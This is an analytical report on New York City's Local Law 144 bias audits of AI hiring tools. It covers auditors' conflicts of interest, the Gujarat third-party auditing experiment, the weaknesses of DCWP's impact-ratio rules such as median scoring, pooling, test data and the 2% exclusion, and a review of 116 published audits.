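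Once hired, the auditor has a reason to please the retailer because it wants its contract renewed. An auditor that reported 0.81 last year and gets 0.79 this year will look for an explanation, probably harder than if the figures had moved the other way. If the auditor also sells the retailer training or software, a bad report puts that income at risk too. And an auditor that previously advised the retailer on reducing bias is now judging the results of its own advice.

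The client also controls most of the data. DCWP lets employers limit the records they supply, for example to one region or period, and asks only that the published summary explain why. One participant in *Auditing Work* said some clients were "frugal" with data until early results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. Another said that clients' first response to a bad result was often that they must have supplied the wrong data, and sometimes they had. But a client that looks for mistakes only after a bad result will correct the errors that made the tool look worse and leave in those that made it look better, so even an auditor who accepts the corrections in good faith will end up with a figure that flatters the tool.

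A published summary gives rates and ratios but not the underlying data, so readers can't tell whether applicants reported their race and sex or someone guessed them. DCWP forbids auditors to infer either, yet participants said that auditors often guessed both from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

In *What Businesses Should Ask Before Hiring an AI Bias Auditor*, the law firm Fisher Phillips warns companies that some bias auditors are less qualified than others and offers a questionnaire for vetting them. A retailer that uses the questionnaire may learn something useful about its auditor, but job applicants won't learn this from reading the audit results. A careful auditor therefore has trouble charging more for careful work, and audit firms compete on price, speed and how easy they are to work with.

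### When honesty pays

An auditor that could soften a bad result has to weigh the future profit it might lose by being honest against the chance and cost of being caught. Suppose it charges the retailer $10,000 a year, keeps $4,000 of that as profit, and can expect five more years of work, worth $20,000 in profit. If an honest bad report has a 50% chance of losing the retailer and a softened one is sure to keep it, honesty costs the auditor $10,000 on average. This year's fee doesn't affect the calculation, because the retailer owes it whatever the report contains.

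If somebody exposes a softened report, assume that the auditor loses its ten other clients, each also worth $20,000, or $200,000 altogether. Softening therefore gains $10,000 and costs $200,000 multiplied by the chance of exposure, so honesty pays if that chance is above 5%. As a formula, honesty pays when

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > chance that honesty loses the client × future profit from that client

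The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Situation | Average gain from softening | Loss if exposed | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| A client that leaves also refuses to pay this year's fee | $15,000 | $200,000 | 7.5% |
| This client also buys advice worth $6,000 a year in profit | $25,000 | $200,000 | 12.5% |
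| Every client buys that advice | $25,000 | $500,000 | 5% |
| The auditor has only two other clients | $10,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| The auditor has 50 other clients | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |

Selling advice to audit clients does the most harm when one client buys far more of it than the others. If every client buys the same amount, the auditor has more to gain from softening its findings for one of them, but also proportionately more business to lose from the rest. Small auditors are the most tempted to soften their findings because they have little other business to protect.

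In New York the chance of exposure is probably well under 5%. DCWP missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found, and DLA Piper notes that the Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement system "ineffective". A reviewer who read only the published summary also couldn't spot missing rows. If the chance is 1%, the auditor in the basic case gains $8,000 by softening.

Exposure might also cost the auditor less than $200,000. DCWP has no auditor's licence to revoke, and clients who want a lenient auditor may not mind learning that theirs is lenient. If only two of the ten other clients left, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 25%.

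The model leaves out conscience, which probably keeps most auditors honest most of the time. In the basic case, an auditor who would give up $8,000 to avoid signing a misleading report stays honest. But a retailer with a bad tool needs to find only one auditor willing to sign, so applicants can be harmed even if most auditors are honest.

The 50% chance of losing the client depends partly on competitors, because the retailer has less reason to leave if no other firm would give it a more favorable report. The retailer can also leave without hiring another auditor. In Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, Paul White, who audits workforce practices at Resolution Economics, says several clients put their audits aside in 2023 after DCWP's final rules let them argue that humans were making the decisions.

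### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat state. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator.

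Gujarat's safeguards were stricter than New York's. The regulator certified auditors, rechecked their credentials every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could stay with a plant for at most three consecutive years. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists beforehand that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then around $800. Among plants outside the new scheme that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

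The economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new arrangement, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying auditors as before. For the 233 plants:

- The economists assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
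- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Random assignment meant that an auditor couldn't lose the client by reporting honestly. The visits made dishonest reports more likely to be caught, and the flat fee covered the cost of the work.

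Under the old arrangement, auditors had been reporting results that favored the plants. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges re-measured, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

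The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the central fund paid them than at plants that hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, firms used to pleasing clients changed their behaviour when the terms changed. A buyer who wants a reliable audit should probably worry more about the contract than about the auditor's reputation.

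About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. When a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was above the limit but below 1.5 times it, so mildly polluting plants had little reason to clean up. The estimated fall in pollution is also somewhat sensitive to extreme readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme ones are capped.

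Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. They think some would fail alone. An auditor who got a higher fee without any checks might keep it or pass some of it back to the plant, and an auditor still chosen by the plant would profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone checked its readings. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. This is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, though other things could have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

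### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have much the same conflict, since the company that issues a debt usually pays the agency that grades it. Griffin and Tang, as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

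Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the pattern fits what the model predicts when the client's future business is worth more.

In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got rating agencies to agree to take payment up front. An agency paid this way doesn't risk its current fee by giving a low rating, but it still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to rate the same issuer's next bond.

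### What carries over to AI audits

In both Gujarat and New York, the audited company or its vendor picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. New York's auditors might also be tempted to report impact ratios just above 0.8, a threshold that lawyers and journalists know even though Local Law 144 doesn't use it. Gujarat's auditors shaded their reports despite certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of being struck off. New York has none of these safeguards, so its auditors are probably not immune to the same pressure.

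But nobody appears to have repeated the measurements behind the New York audits and compared the results, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The case that payment has biased the New York audits therefore rests on the similarity of incentives and on what auditors told interviewers. At least some auditors have been willing to displease the city. Fleischer-Black reports that the auditors for Morgan Stanley and NBCUniversal followed the required scoring formula but stated that they would have assessed something different.

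In an audit for The Hartford, an insurer, the auditor warned that small samples could make the ratios "volatile or meaningless". The warning was fair, since the audit covered two jobs with about 140 applications each, but it was also convenient for the client, because some of the ratios were as low as 0.33.

Checking would be harder in New York. A college can take its own readings at a chimney, but a second auditor who gets the same spreadsheet from the same client will calculate the same ratios, including any errors caused by missing rows. A useful re-check would need the original records from the vendor's system, which auditors already struggle to get.

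Employers in New York also have an easier option than finding a lenient auditor, because they can withhold a report with a bad ratio and face very little risk. A Gujarat plant that failed to file a report risked closure, though about 30% of plants filed nothing anyway. An employer in New York may therefore not need to pressure its auditor. The auditor can then be frank, but nobody else will see the report.

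The published results fit this account, but they would also fit lenient auditing. Gerchick and colleagues mention one auditor who gives tools a pass or fail on various standards, and they found no published report with a fail. Either the auditor fails nobody, or clients that fail don't publish. If DCWP began fining employers that publish nothing, auditors would probably face more pressure to produce results their clients could publish.

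The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator received the reports and punished the worst offenders. DCWP does neither, so more honest audits wouldn't by themselves give a vendor much reason to fix its tool, though lawsuits might.

Auditors in a market with a few large firms could behave somewhat better than Gujarat's did, because a firm with many clients has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this general point and found signs in related work that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they also note that reporting in concentrated US markets hasn't reliably stayed honest without regulators. New York's leading auditors had about nine published reports each over more than a year, so they are closer to the basic case in the table than to the firm with 50 other clients.

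### The case for working closely with clients

Several participants in *Auditing Work* thought that stricter independence would make audits worse. One said that auditors had to work closely with clients to improve their data management before a good audit was possible. Other interviews make this plausible. Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and argued that they therefore couldn't be biased, and vendors withheld records. An auditor who only requested records once a year and gave no help would often have received poor ones.

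Participants also thought the work had some lasting benefits. Clients ended up with a single document describing each AI system and a shared vocabulary for discussing it, and one adviser said ordinary staff came to feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These accounts come from the people selling the services, and the researchers didn't interview the clients.

Somebody has to help clients with their data, but it needn't be the firm that signs the audit. The two participants who refused to be called auditors had already made that distinction. The retailer could pay one firm to sort out its records in the spring and another to calculate the ratios in the autumn. The second firm would have no advice of its own to defend and no training contract to protect, though it would still want to be hired again the next year.

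Splitting the work costs more, and an employer that can buy the whole audit for $1,950 has little reason to pay for two firms when readers can't tell the difference. An auditor who learns a client's systems over several years also does better work for less money. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest that reformers might assign them for longer than a year. A fixed term of three years, say, would let the auditor learn the retailer's data without worrying each autumn about the next contract. The pressure would return in the final year, unless the retailer had agreed from the start to hire someone else afterward.

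## Specifying what the bias audit calculates

Once the retailer has hired an auditor, the two have to agree on what to calculate. DCWP fixed the formula for the impact ratio but left much else open, including which applicants to count. An auditor can get the arithmetic right and still report a perfect ratio of 1.0 for a tool that badly disadvantages one group.

### Selection rate or scoring rate

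Under DCWP's final rule, if a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above that median. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio the same way from either rate.

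Many tools can be described as either scoring tools or selection tools. The retailer's software might score applicants from 0 to 100, and recruiters might then interview everyone above 70. An auditor will use the median if they treat the software as a scoring tool, or the cut-off of 70 if they treat it as a selection tool. DCWP gives no clear instruction for scores that the employer turns into selections, so the retailer will prefer whichever description produces the higher ratios.

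Selection rates also make a tool that rejects few people look fairer than it is. Suppose an early screen rejects 5% of men and 10% of women. It rejects women at twice the rate, but their impact ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, because the formula counts the people who move forward. The ratios can also mislead when a label is unfavorable. If a tool tags 20% of men and 40% of women as a "weak match", women have the higher classification rate, so their ratio is 1.0 and men's is 0.5. A reader who doesn't know what the label means will think the tool favors women.

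### From the mean to the median

Before DCWP switched to the median, its first draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), defined the ratio for a scoring tool as a group's average score divided by the average score of the highest-scoring group. In the draft's example, a tool scored applicants for "culture fit". White men averaged 86 and Hispanic women 47, so the ratio for Hispanic women was 0.55.

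A ratio of average scores depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, nobody's rank changes, but the ratio becomes 147/186, or 0.79. Adding 200 points makes it 0.86, so a vendor could have passed the four-fifths threshold by renumbering its scale.

The median doesn't have this flaw, because adding the same number to every score raises the median by the same amount. DCWP switched to the median in the second draft, in December 2022. TruEra, an AI software company that had recommended the change, welcomed it in a letter that DCWP published in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

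### When the employer takes only the top scorers

The median creates a different problem, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the retailer, which interviews the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Above the median score | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.0 |
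| In the top 100 | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 0.25 |

An auditor using scoring rates would correctly report 1.0, although an applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview.

Experts warned the city about this before it finished the rule. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members include specialists in hiring tests, told DCWP that the median method appears in none of the authoritative texts on adverse impact and is not a common measure in case law. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, suggested calculating the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and pointed out that this needs no extra data. DCWP kept only the median, but it did start requiring employers to publish the number of applicants in each group for scoring tools, as the audit firm BABL AI had asked, so readers can at least see how small the groups are.

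The most detailed critique came from the audit firm Holistic AI. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which two groups have the same mean and median but different spreads. In one, both groups' scores centre on 50, with a standard deviation of 6 in group A and 14 in group B. The ratio between the groups is 1.0 whether it is calculated from means or medians. But if the employer advances only applicants who score above 60, about 5% of group A and 24% of group B advance, so group A's ratio is 0.2.

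They also looked at real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and advanced everyone who scored above 50 out of 100. Checking each model for both gender and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16, using the median instead of the real cut-off made no difference to which groups fell below 0.8. In three, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. In one model, for example, applicants of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the remaining comparison, Asian applicants had a ratio of just under 0.80 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off.

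Four disagreements in 20 is not many, and one of them came from the difference between 0.80 and 0.79. But this was an easy test, because a cut-off in the middle of the scale is likely to fall near the median. The data can't show how often the median would mislead an employer that interviews the top 5%.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both detect differences that the median misses, but in their simplest form they give equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would use. The researchers accept that when the employer's cut-off is known, calculating the ordinary selection ratio at that cut-off is better. The retailer knows it interviews 100 people, so it could ask for the ratio at the cut-off that selects those 100.

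Tied scores can also change the result. Suppose a tool awards one to five stars and the median applicant gets three. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B get four or five stars, group B's ratio is 0.5. If the auditor also counts everyone with exactly three stars, the shares might be 80% for group A and 85% for group B, and the lowest ratio rises to 0.94. DCWP's wording, "above the sample's median score", supports excluding the ties, but Filippi and colleagues' formula for the city's measure includes them. A business group, the Partnership for New York City, asked how to treat scores that employers group into bands, but the final rule contains no answer.

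### Groups and the group they are compared with

DCWP took the groups from the federal EEO-1 form, which has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories. The auditor must calculate ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each of the 14 combinations, so a full table has 23 ratios. The combinations matter because a tool can treat women and Black applicants fairly well on average and still reject Black women at a disproportionate rate.

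BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked DCWP to drop the combinations because the EEOC doesn't require them. The psychologists' society objected more persuasively that ratios for very small groups are unstable. DCWP makes this worse because it requires every group to be compared with the one that has the highest rate, and among many small groups that will often be the luckiest one. Suppose a perfectly fair tool advances half of all applicants, and each of the 14 combined groups has 50 people. By chance alone, the highest group's rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest group's about 38%, a ratio of about 0.6. An employer with a fair tool therefore has an honest reason to want more data or fewer groups.

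The 2% rule can reduce the number of groups, because it lets the auditor leave out of the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. On a natural reading, an excluded group also can't be the benchmark. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool advances nine of the 15 people (60%) in a small group, 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

| | Small group (60%) | Group A (50%) | Group B (40%) |
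|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio with the small group | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ratio without it | excluded | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Excluding the small group raises group B's ratio to the four-fifths threshold. The exclusion is easy to defend because 15 people are too few for a reliable benchmark. But the auditor may make that decision after seeing the results, and a client would want a small group excluded only when it has the highest or lowest rate.

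A percentage is also a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to analyse. The auditor must keep a group of five in a sample of 200 applicants but may drop a group of 1,900 from a sample of 100,000.

The published summary must explain why the auditor excluded a group and give the group's number of applicants and its rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the highest one. In DCWP's example of a CV-screening tool, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could have excluded them and left no ratio below 0.8 in the table.

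The same example contains an error that shows why readers should add up the rows. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 advanced, for a ratio of 0.97. The table of combined groups lists 395 Hispanic men and women, of whom 172 advanced, which makes the ratio 0.84. The figures for every other racial group match across the two tables.

The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their race or sex. The summary must give their number, which is 250 in the city's example, but doesn't have to give the share of them who advanced, so the audit won't show whether the tool treats them differently. BSA gave DCWP the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom 750 disclose these details. It argued that the result would be misleading and used this as a reason against publishing the figures, but publishing the selection rate of the other 250 would have been a simpler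 remedy.

### Real records or test data

An audit must use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, unless there is too little for "a statistically significant bias audit". In that case, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data, but must explain why and describe where the data came from.

The meaning of a "statistically significant" audit is unclear, because significance normally describes a difference between groups. DCWP lets the auditor decide what qualifies. It also tells employers that don't collect applicants' race and sex to use test data. This gives a retailer that suspects its tool is biased a reason not to ask about race or sex.

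The choice of test data can guarantee a good result. A vendor could take 500 CVs, make a copy of each, label one set male and the other female, and run both through the tool. If the tool reads only the CVs and not the labels, the impact ratio will be exactly 1.0, however the tool treats real men and women. An auditor who changed the names on the CVs would learn more, but only about how the tool responds to names. DCWP's requirements would allow either method.

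Two business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce and BSA, asked for test data to be the default in audits that vendors commission, arguing in part that real records contain sensitive information and may be held by many employers. These are real difficulties, but a vendor that builds its own test data also controls the result. DCWP refused, and under the final rule an employer with three years of sufficient records may not use test data.

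The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked DCWP to require all of an employer's records since the previous audit. That would have stopped the retailer from limiting the data to its best six months, but DCWP didn't adopt it.

### Pooling employers and jobs

Pooled data combine records from several employers or jobs. The retailer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the auditor to report the retailer's own ratio separately.

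Suppose the tool advances 100 of the retailer's 250 male applicants and 50 of its 250 female applicants, so the ratio for women is 0.5. Other employers contribute 24,750 men and 24,750 women, and the tool advances 40% of each. In the combined pool, 40% of men and 39.8% of women advance, so the ratio is 0.995. The retailer can lawfully post this figure on its careers page. A client with a bad record would want the largest pool it could find, and its vendor would probably be willing to supply one.

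The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed letting auditors add other employers' records only as needed to reach a meaningful conclusion, and requiring them to show the employer's own data separately. DCWP didn't adopt this either. ADP, a payroll and human-resources company, told DCWP that separate audits for every employer would burden small and medium-sized businesses with duplicated work. The objection is reasonable, because an employer with 60 applicants can't produce stable ratios for 23 groups. But showing each employer's own results on a separate line would have taken almost no extra work where the records existed.

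The pooled records also don't have to come from similar jobs. According to DCWP, companies that hire for different positions can share an audit.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 (group B) |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 (group A) |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

If job 1 is store manager and job 2 is cashier, the tool steers group A towards the better-paid work, but the pooled audit shows perfect equality.

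Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose the tool advances 60% of everyone who applies for one job and 10% of everyone who applies for another. If 80 of 100 men apply for the first job, 80 of 100 women apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, 50 men and 20 women advance. The pooled ratio for women is 0.4, although the tool treated men and women identically within each job. This employer would want separate results by job, and DCWP's rule doesn't prohibit its auditor from providing them. Employers can therefore choose whichever method makes their tool look less biased.

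Separate results rely on smaller samples, which produce more low ratios by chance. Credo AI raised this with DCWP and asked for guidance on reading many ratios together, but the final rule includes none.

### No pass mark, and no test of whether the tool works

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for the audit and does not require employers to fix a tool with poor results. DCWP's example of a scoring audit, for a "culture fit" tool, shows impact ratios of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. Applicants who think a tool discriminated against them have to take the claim to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

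A reasonable argument against a fixed pass mark is that some groups are very small. The 0.33 comes from three Asian women out of 12, and one more would have raised it to 0.44. With groups this small, a fixed pass mark would fail many fair tools and put more pressure on auditors to find a passing number. The 0.8 threshold is so familiar that even Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the audit firm Eticas.ai, write as if the New York law relied on it.

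The audit also does not cover age or disability. The law would have allowed DCWP to require more than race and sex, and Data & Society urged the agency to treat the federal categories as a minimum. It cited a test by journalists in which a video-interview tool rated candidates' personalities differently when they wore glasses or a headscarf. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned that many applicants may not want to disclose a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation. That is a good reason to be cautious about those categories but a weak reason to leave out age, the basis of the claim against Workday.

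The largest omission is job validity, meaning whether the score predicts job performance. A tool that selected applicants by coin toss would score close to 1.0 in a large enough sample. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told DCWP about her team's tests of two personality-prediction tools sold for hiring, Crystal and Humantic AI. Crystal often produced different profiles when the researchers submitted the same CV as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI produced different profiles of the same person from a CV and from a LinkedIn page. A tool this inconsistent could still do very well in the audit if it treated every group equally badly.

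Validity is also central to an employer's defence in a disparate-impact case, so an audit that omits evidence of it gives a court or an applicant only part of the information they need.

### What one firm learned by automating the audits

Eticas.ai ran into several of these gaps when it turned the city's requirements into software. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that the population breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data didn't come from New York. They recommend using only records from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits easier to compare and stop clients from choosing convenient dates, but it would shrink the samples and push more small employers towards test data.

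The paper also recommends abolishing the 2% rule. In the 2020 census figures it cites, women of two or more races make up 1.83% of New Yorkers and men of two or more races 1.57%, so auditors could drop both groups even though together they exceed 2%. Native American and Native Hawaiian New Yorkers fall far below the threshold. The paper overstates the problem by saying the law systematically excludes these groups, since exclusion is optional and applicants may not mirror the city's population. Even so, the rule is most likely to leave out of the ratios the groups about which the least is known.

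Their broader complaint is that a ratio calculated from the tool's output can't show who was eventually hired, or whether the tool relied on a stand-in for race, such as the languages a person speaks. This is true, but Eticas has a commercial reason to stress it. It sells its New York product, ITACA_144, as a "lite" version of a larger platform, ITACA_OS, which it says tracks bias before, during and after the model's decision.

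Their most useful proposal would do less to increase their own sales. Because auditors depend on data from the client, regulators would pick a small random share of audited systems and examine each one fully, running it with its developers and auditors. This resembles the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat and would catch rows missing from the client's data.

### The case for a simple fixed metric

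An auditor can calculate the impact ratio from a list of applicants with their group and result, without access to the model or years of data on job performance. This keeps the price low enough for small employers. Readers can quickly compare two summaries, at least when the data behind them are similar. Employment lawyers are also familiar with selection-rate ratios, and DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, though the psychologists' objection shows that the median version lacks the same precedent.

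A fixed formula also limits shopping around for auditors. If auditors could choose among ten fairness measures, a client could hire the auditor whose preferred measure suited its tool. The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA wanted employers to publish "a statement on adverse impact" instead of the ratios, which would have left readers with nothing to check. Requiring published numbers is probably the best feature of DCWP's rule.

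The audit could report more than one number and keep the advantages of simplicity, though. Credo AI's four percentiles, a row for each job and a separate line for the employer's own records would all be fixed calculations on data that the auditor often already has. Most of the freedom that helps clients comes from choosing the records and groups, and DCWP could have restricted those choices more without making the mathematics harder.

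DCWP's requirements are a minimum, so the retailer can ask for these extra figures in its contract and need not publish them. It may hesitate, because a ratio of 0.25 among the top 100 applicants would be valuable evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. The standard calculation produces a ratio of 1.0 from the same applicants, costs less, and is safer to have on file.

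## What 116 published bias audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit that employers and vendors published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports. Because one report often covers several tools or jobs, they counted each combination of publisher, vendor, tool, job, auditor and year as one audit, for a total of 116.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had already criticised these audits. In an article on its website, the ACLU of Florida calls them incomplete evaluations of bias and discrimination. But the team published its data and code, so sceptics can repeat the counts.

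### Finding the audits

There was no central register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They also compared their list with other researchers' lists. When they found one audit on an auditor's site, they looked there for more. This probably turned up more audits from firms that display their clients' reports together, so the list may overstate those firms' share of the market.

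Thirty-one organisations, some of them vendors, had posted the reports. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. The gap doesn't measure how many companies break the law, because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition and some of those companies may not hire in New York. None of the audits dealt only with promotion, which the law also covers.

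Some audits disappeared during the search. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with the new year's at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They had to drop one report because its publisher took it down before they had saved it.

The researchers could find a 2024 version of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The absence of the other 12 is hard to interpret, partly because any vendors among their publishers had no duty to publish. The study doesn't check whether those 12 had worse ratios in 2023 than the 13 that continued. The public dataset would allow that comparison, though 25 reports would give only a rough answer.

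A new report didn't always mean new evidence, either. Some 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period of data as the 2023 ones.

### Where the data came from

Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16%, or about seven, used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

Some of the test data had no connection with the tool being audited. In an audit of a tool from the vendor Landed, the applicants' scores came from random.uniform, a Python function that returns a random number within a chosen range. If the auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median in a large sample, and every impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of which hiring tool is being audited.

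In an audit of an image-analysis system from HackerRank, which sells coding tests for job applicants, every group in the test data had the same selection rate. A tool that flags everybody or nobody in the test set would also produce equal rates. The result may be accurate, but readers can infer very little from it about how the system treats real applicants.

The reports that used historical data were also often hard to interpret, because the city lets employers pool their records and the researchers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They couldn't identify the job in 62% of the 116 audits, though the law doesn't explicitly require audits to include it. In 86%, they couldn't identify the date the tool was first used, which is legally required. Four audits didn't name the auditor, so outsiders can't check whether the auditor was independent.

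### The same results at different employers

Several employers posted what looked like the same analysis without saying so. Gerchick and colleagues call these silent duplicates, defined as rows in which the tool, group, number of applications and other key details all match. JetBlue, the bank Citizens, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington had all posted audits of assessment tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of their figures seemed to come from the same calculations. Data pooling, which would be lawful, could explain this. But an applicant comparing JetBlue's audit with Pfizer's would think she was seeing separate results for two employers, when some of the numbers were repeated.

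Results also repeated within a single report. Burlington's 2023 audit sorted applicants into three tiers and calculated the ratios twice, once counting only the top tier as selected and once counting the top two. Both calculations gave the same result for women of two or more races. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a small group might have nobody in the middle tier.

DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with silent duplicates, and all but one concerned HireVue tools. That may reflect badly on DCI, or it may only be a result of how much detail DCI publishes. The definition of a silent duplicate requires matching application counts, so an auditor that omits the counts can't have one.

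### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The paper's abstract reports this with an ambiguous double negative. Of the individual sex, race and combined tables, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. If every audit had all three tables, audits with a low ratio had an average of about 1.3 tables containing one.

All of the low ratios came from tables by race or by race and sex combined, where groups are smaller than in the tables by sex alone. In 41% of the tables with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group had the low rate or which group it was compared with.

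Many of these results could be due to chance in small groups, even if the tools were perfectly fair, so the 53% is poor evidence that half the tools discriminate. It is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that employers hide bad audits, because many employers published a figure that a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote. They may have worried less about a low ratio for a dozen people than they would have about a low ratio for women as a whole.

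The researchers also found that 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. This should be impossible under the city's formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest rate. In one audit, the auditor seems to have taken the highest rate only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data, but published ratios for smaller groups too. If a smaller group advances 60% of the time and the highest rate among the larger groups is 50%, the smaller group's ratio is 1.2.

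Apparently all the other ratios above 1 came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools for the four companies above. DCI deserves credit for describing in its reports how it combined the data, but its method sometimes used a group other than the most selected one as the benchmark. A lower benchmark raises every ratio in the table. For example, a group that advances 40% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 against a benchmark of 50% but 0.67 against one of 60%. Applying the city's formula strictly would probably raise the 53% figure.

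DCI also strongly affects all these percentages. If nearly all the audits with ratios above 1 are DCI's, then its nine or so reports contain about 60 of the 116 audits, because it reports separately on each skill a tool measures and on different kinds of job. The other 35 reports contain fewer than 60. So "53% of audits" describes DCI's HireVue work more than the market. An auditor who breaks results down by job will also show more low ratios than one who publishes a single pooled table, even if the tools are equally fair.

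### Why an earlier study found 96% above 0.8

*Null Compliance*, the study that sent students to look for audits, reported that 96% of published audit reports had impact ratios above 0.8. But its counts are of individual ratios. Nine of the 386 ratios in its 13 different reports were low, so about 98% were above the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. The nine low ratios in *Null Compliance* could all be in one report or spread over nine, so the share of its reports with a low ratio could be anywhere from 8% to 69%.

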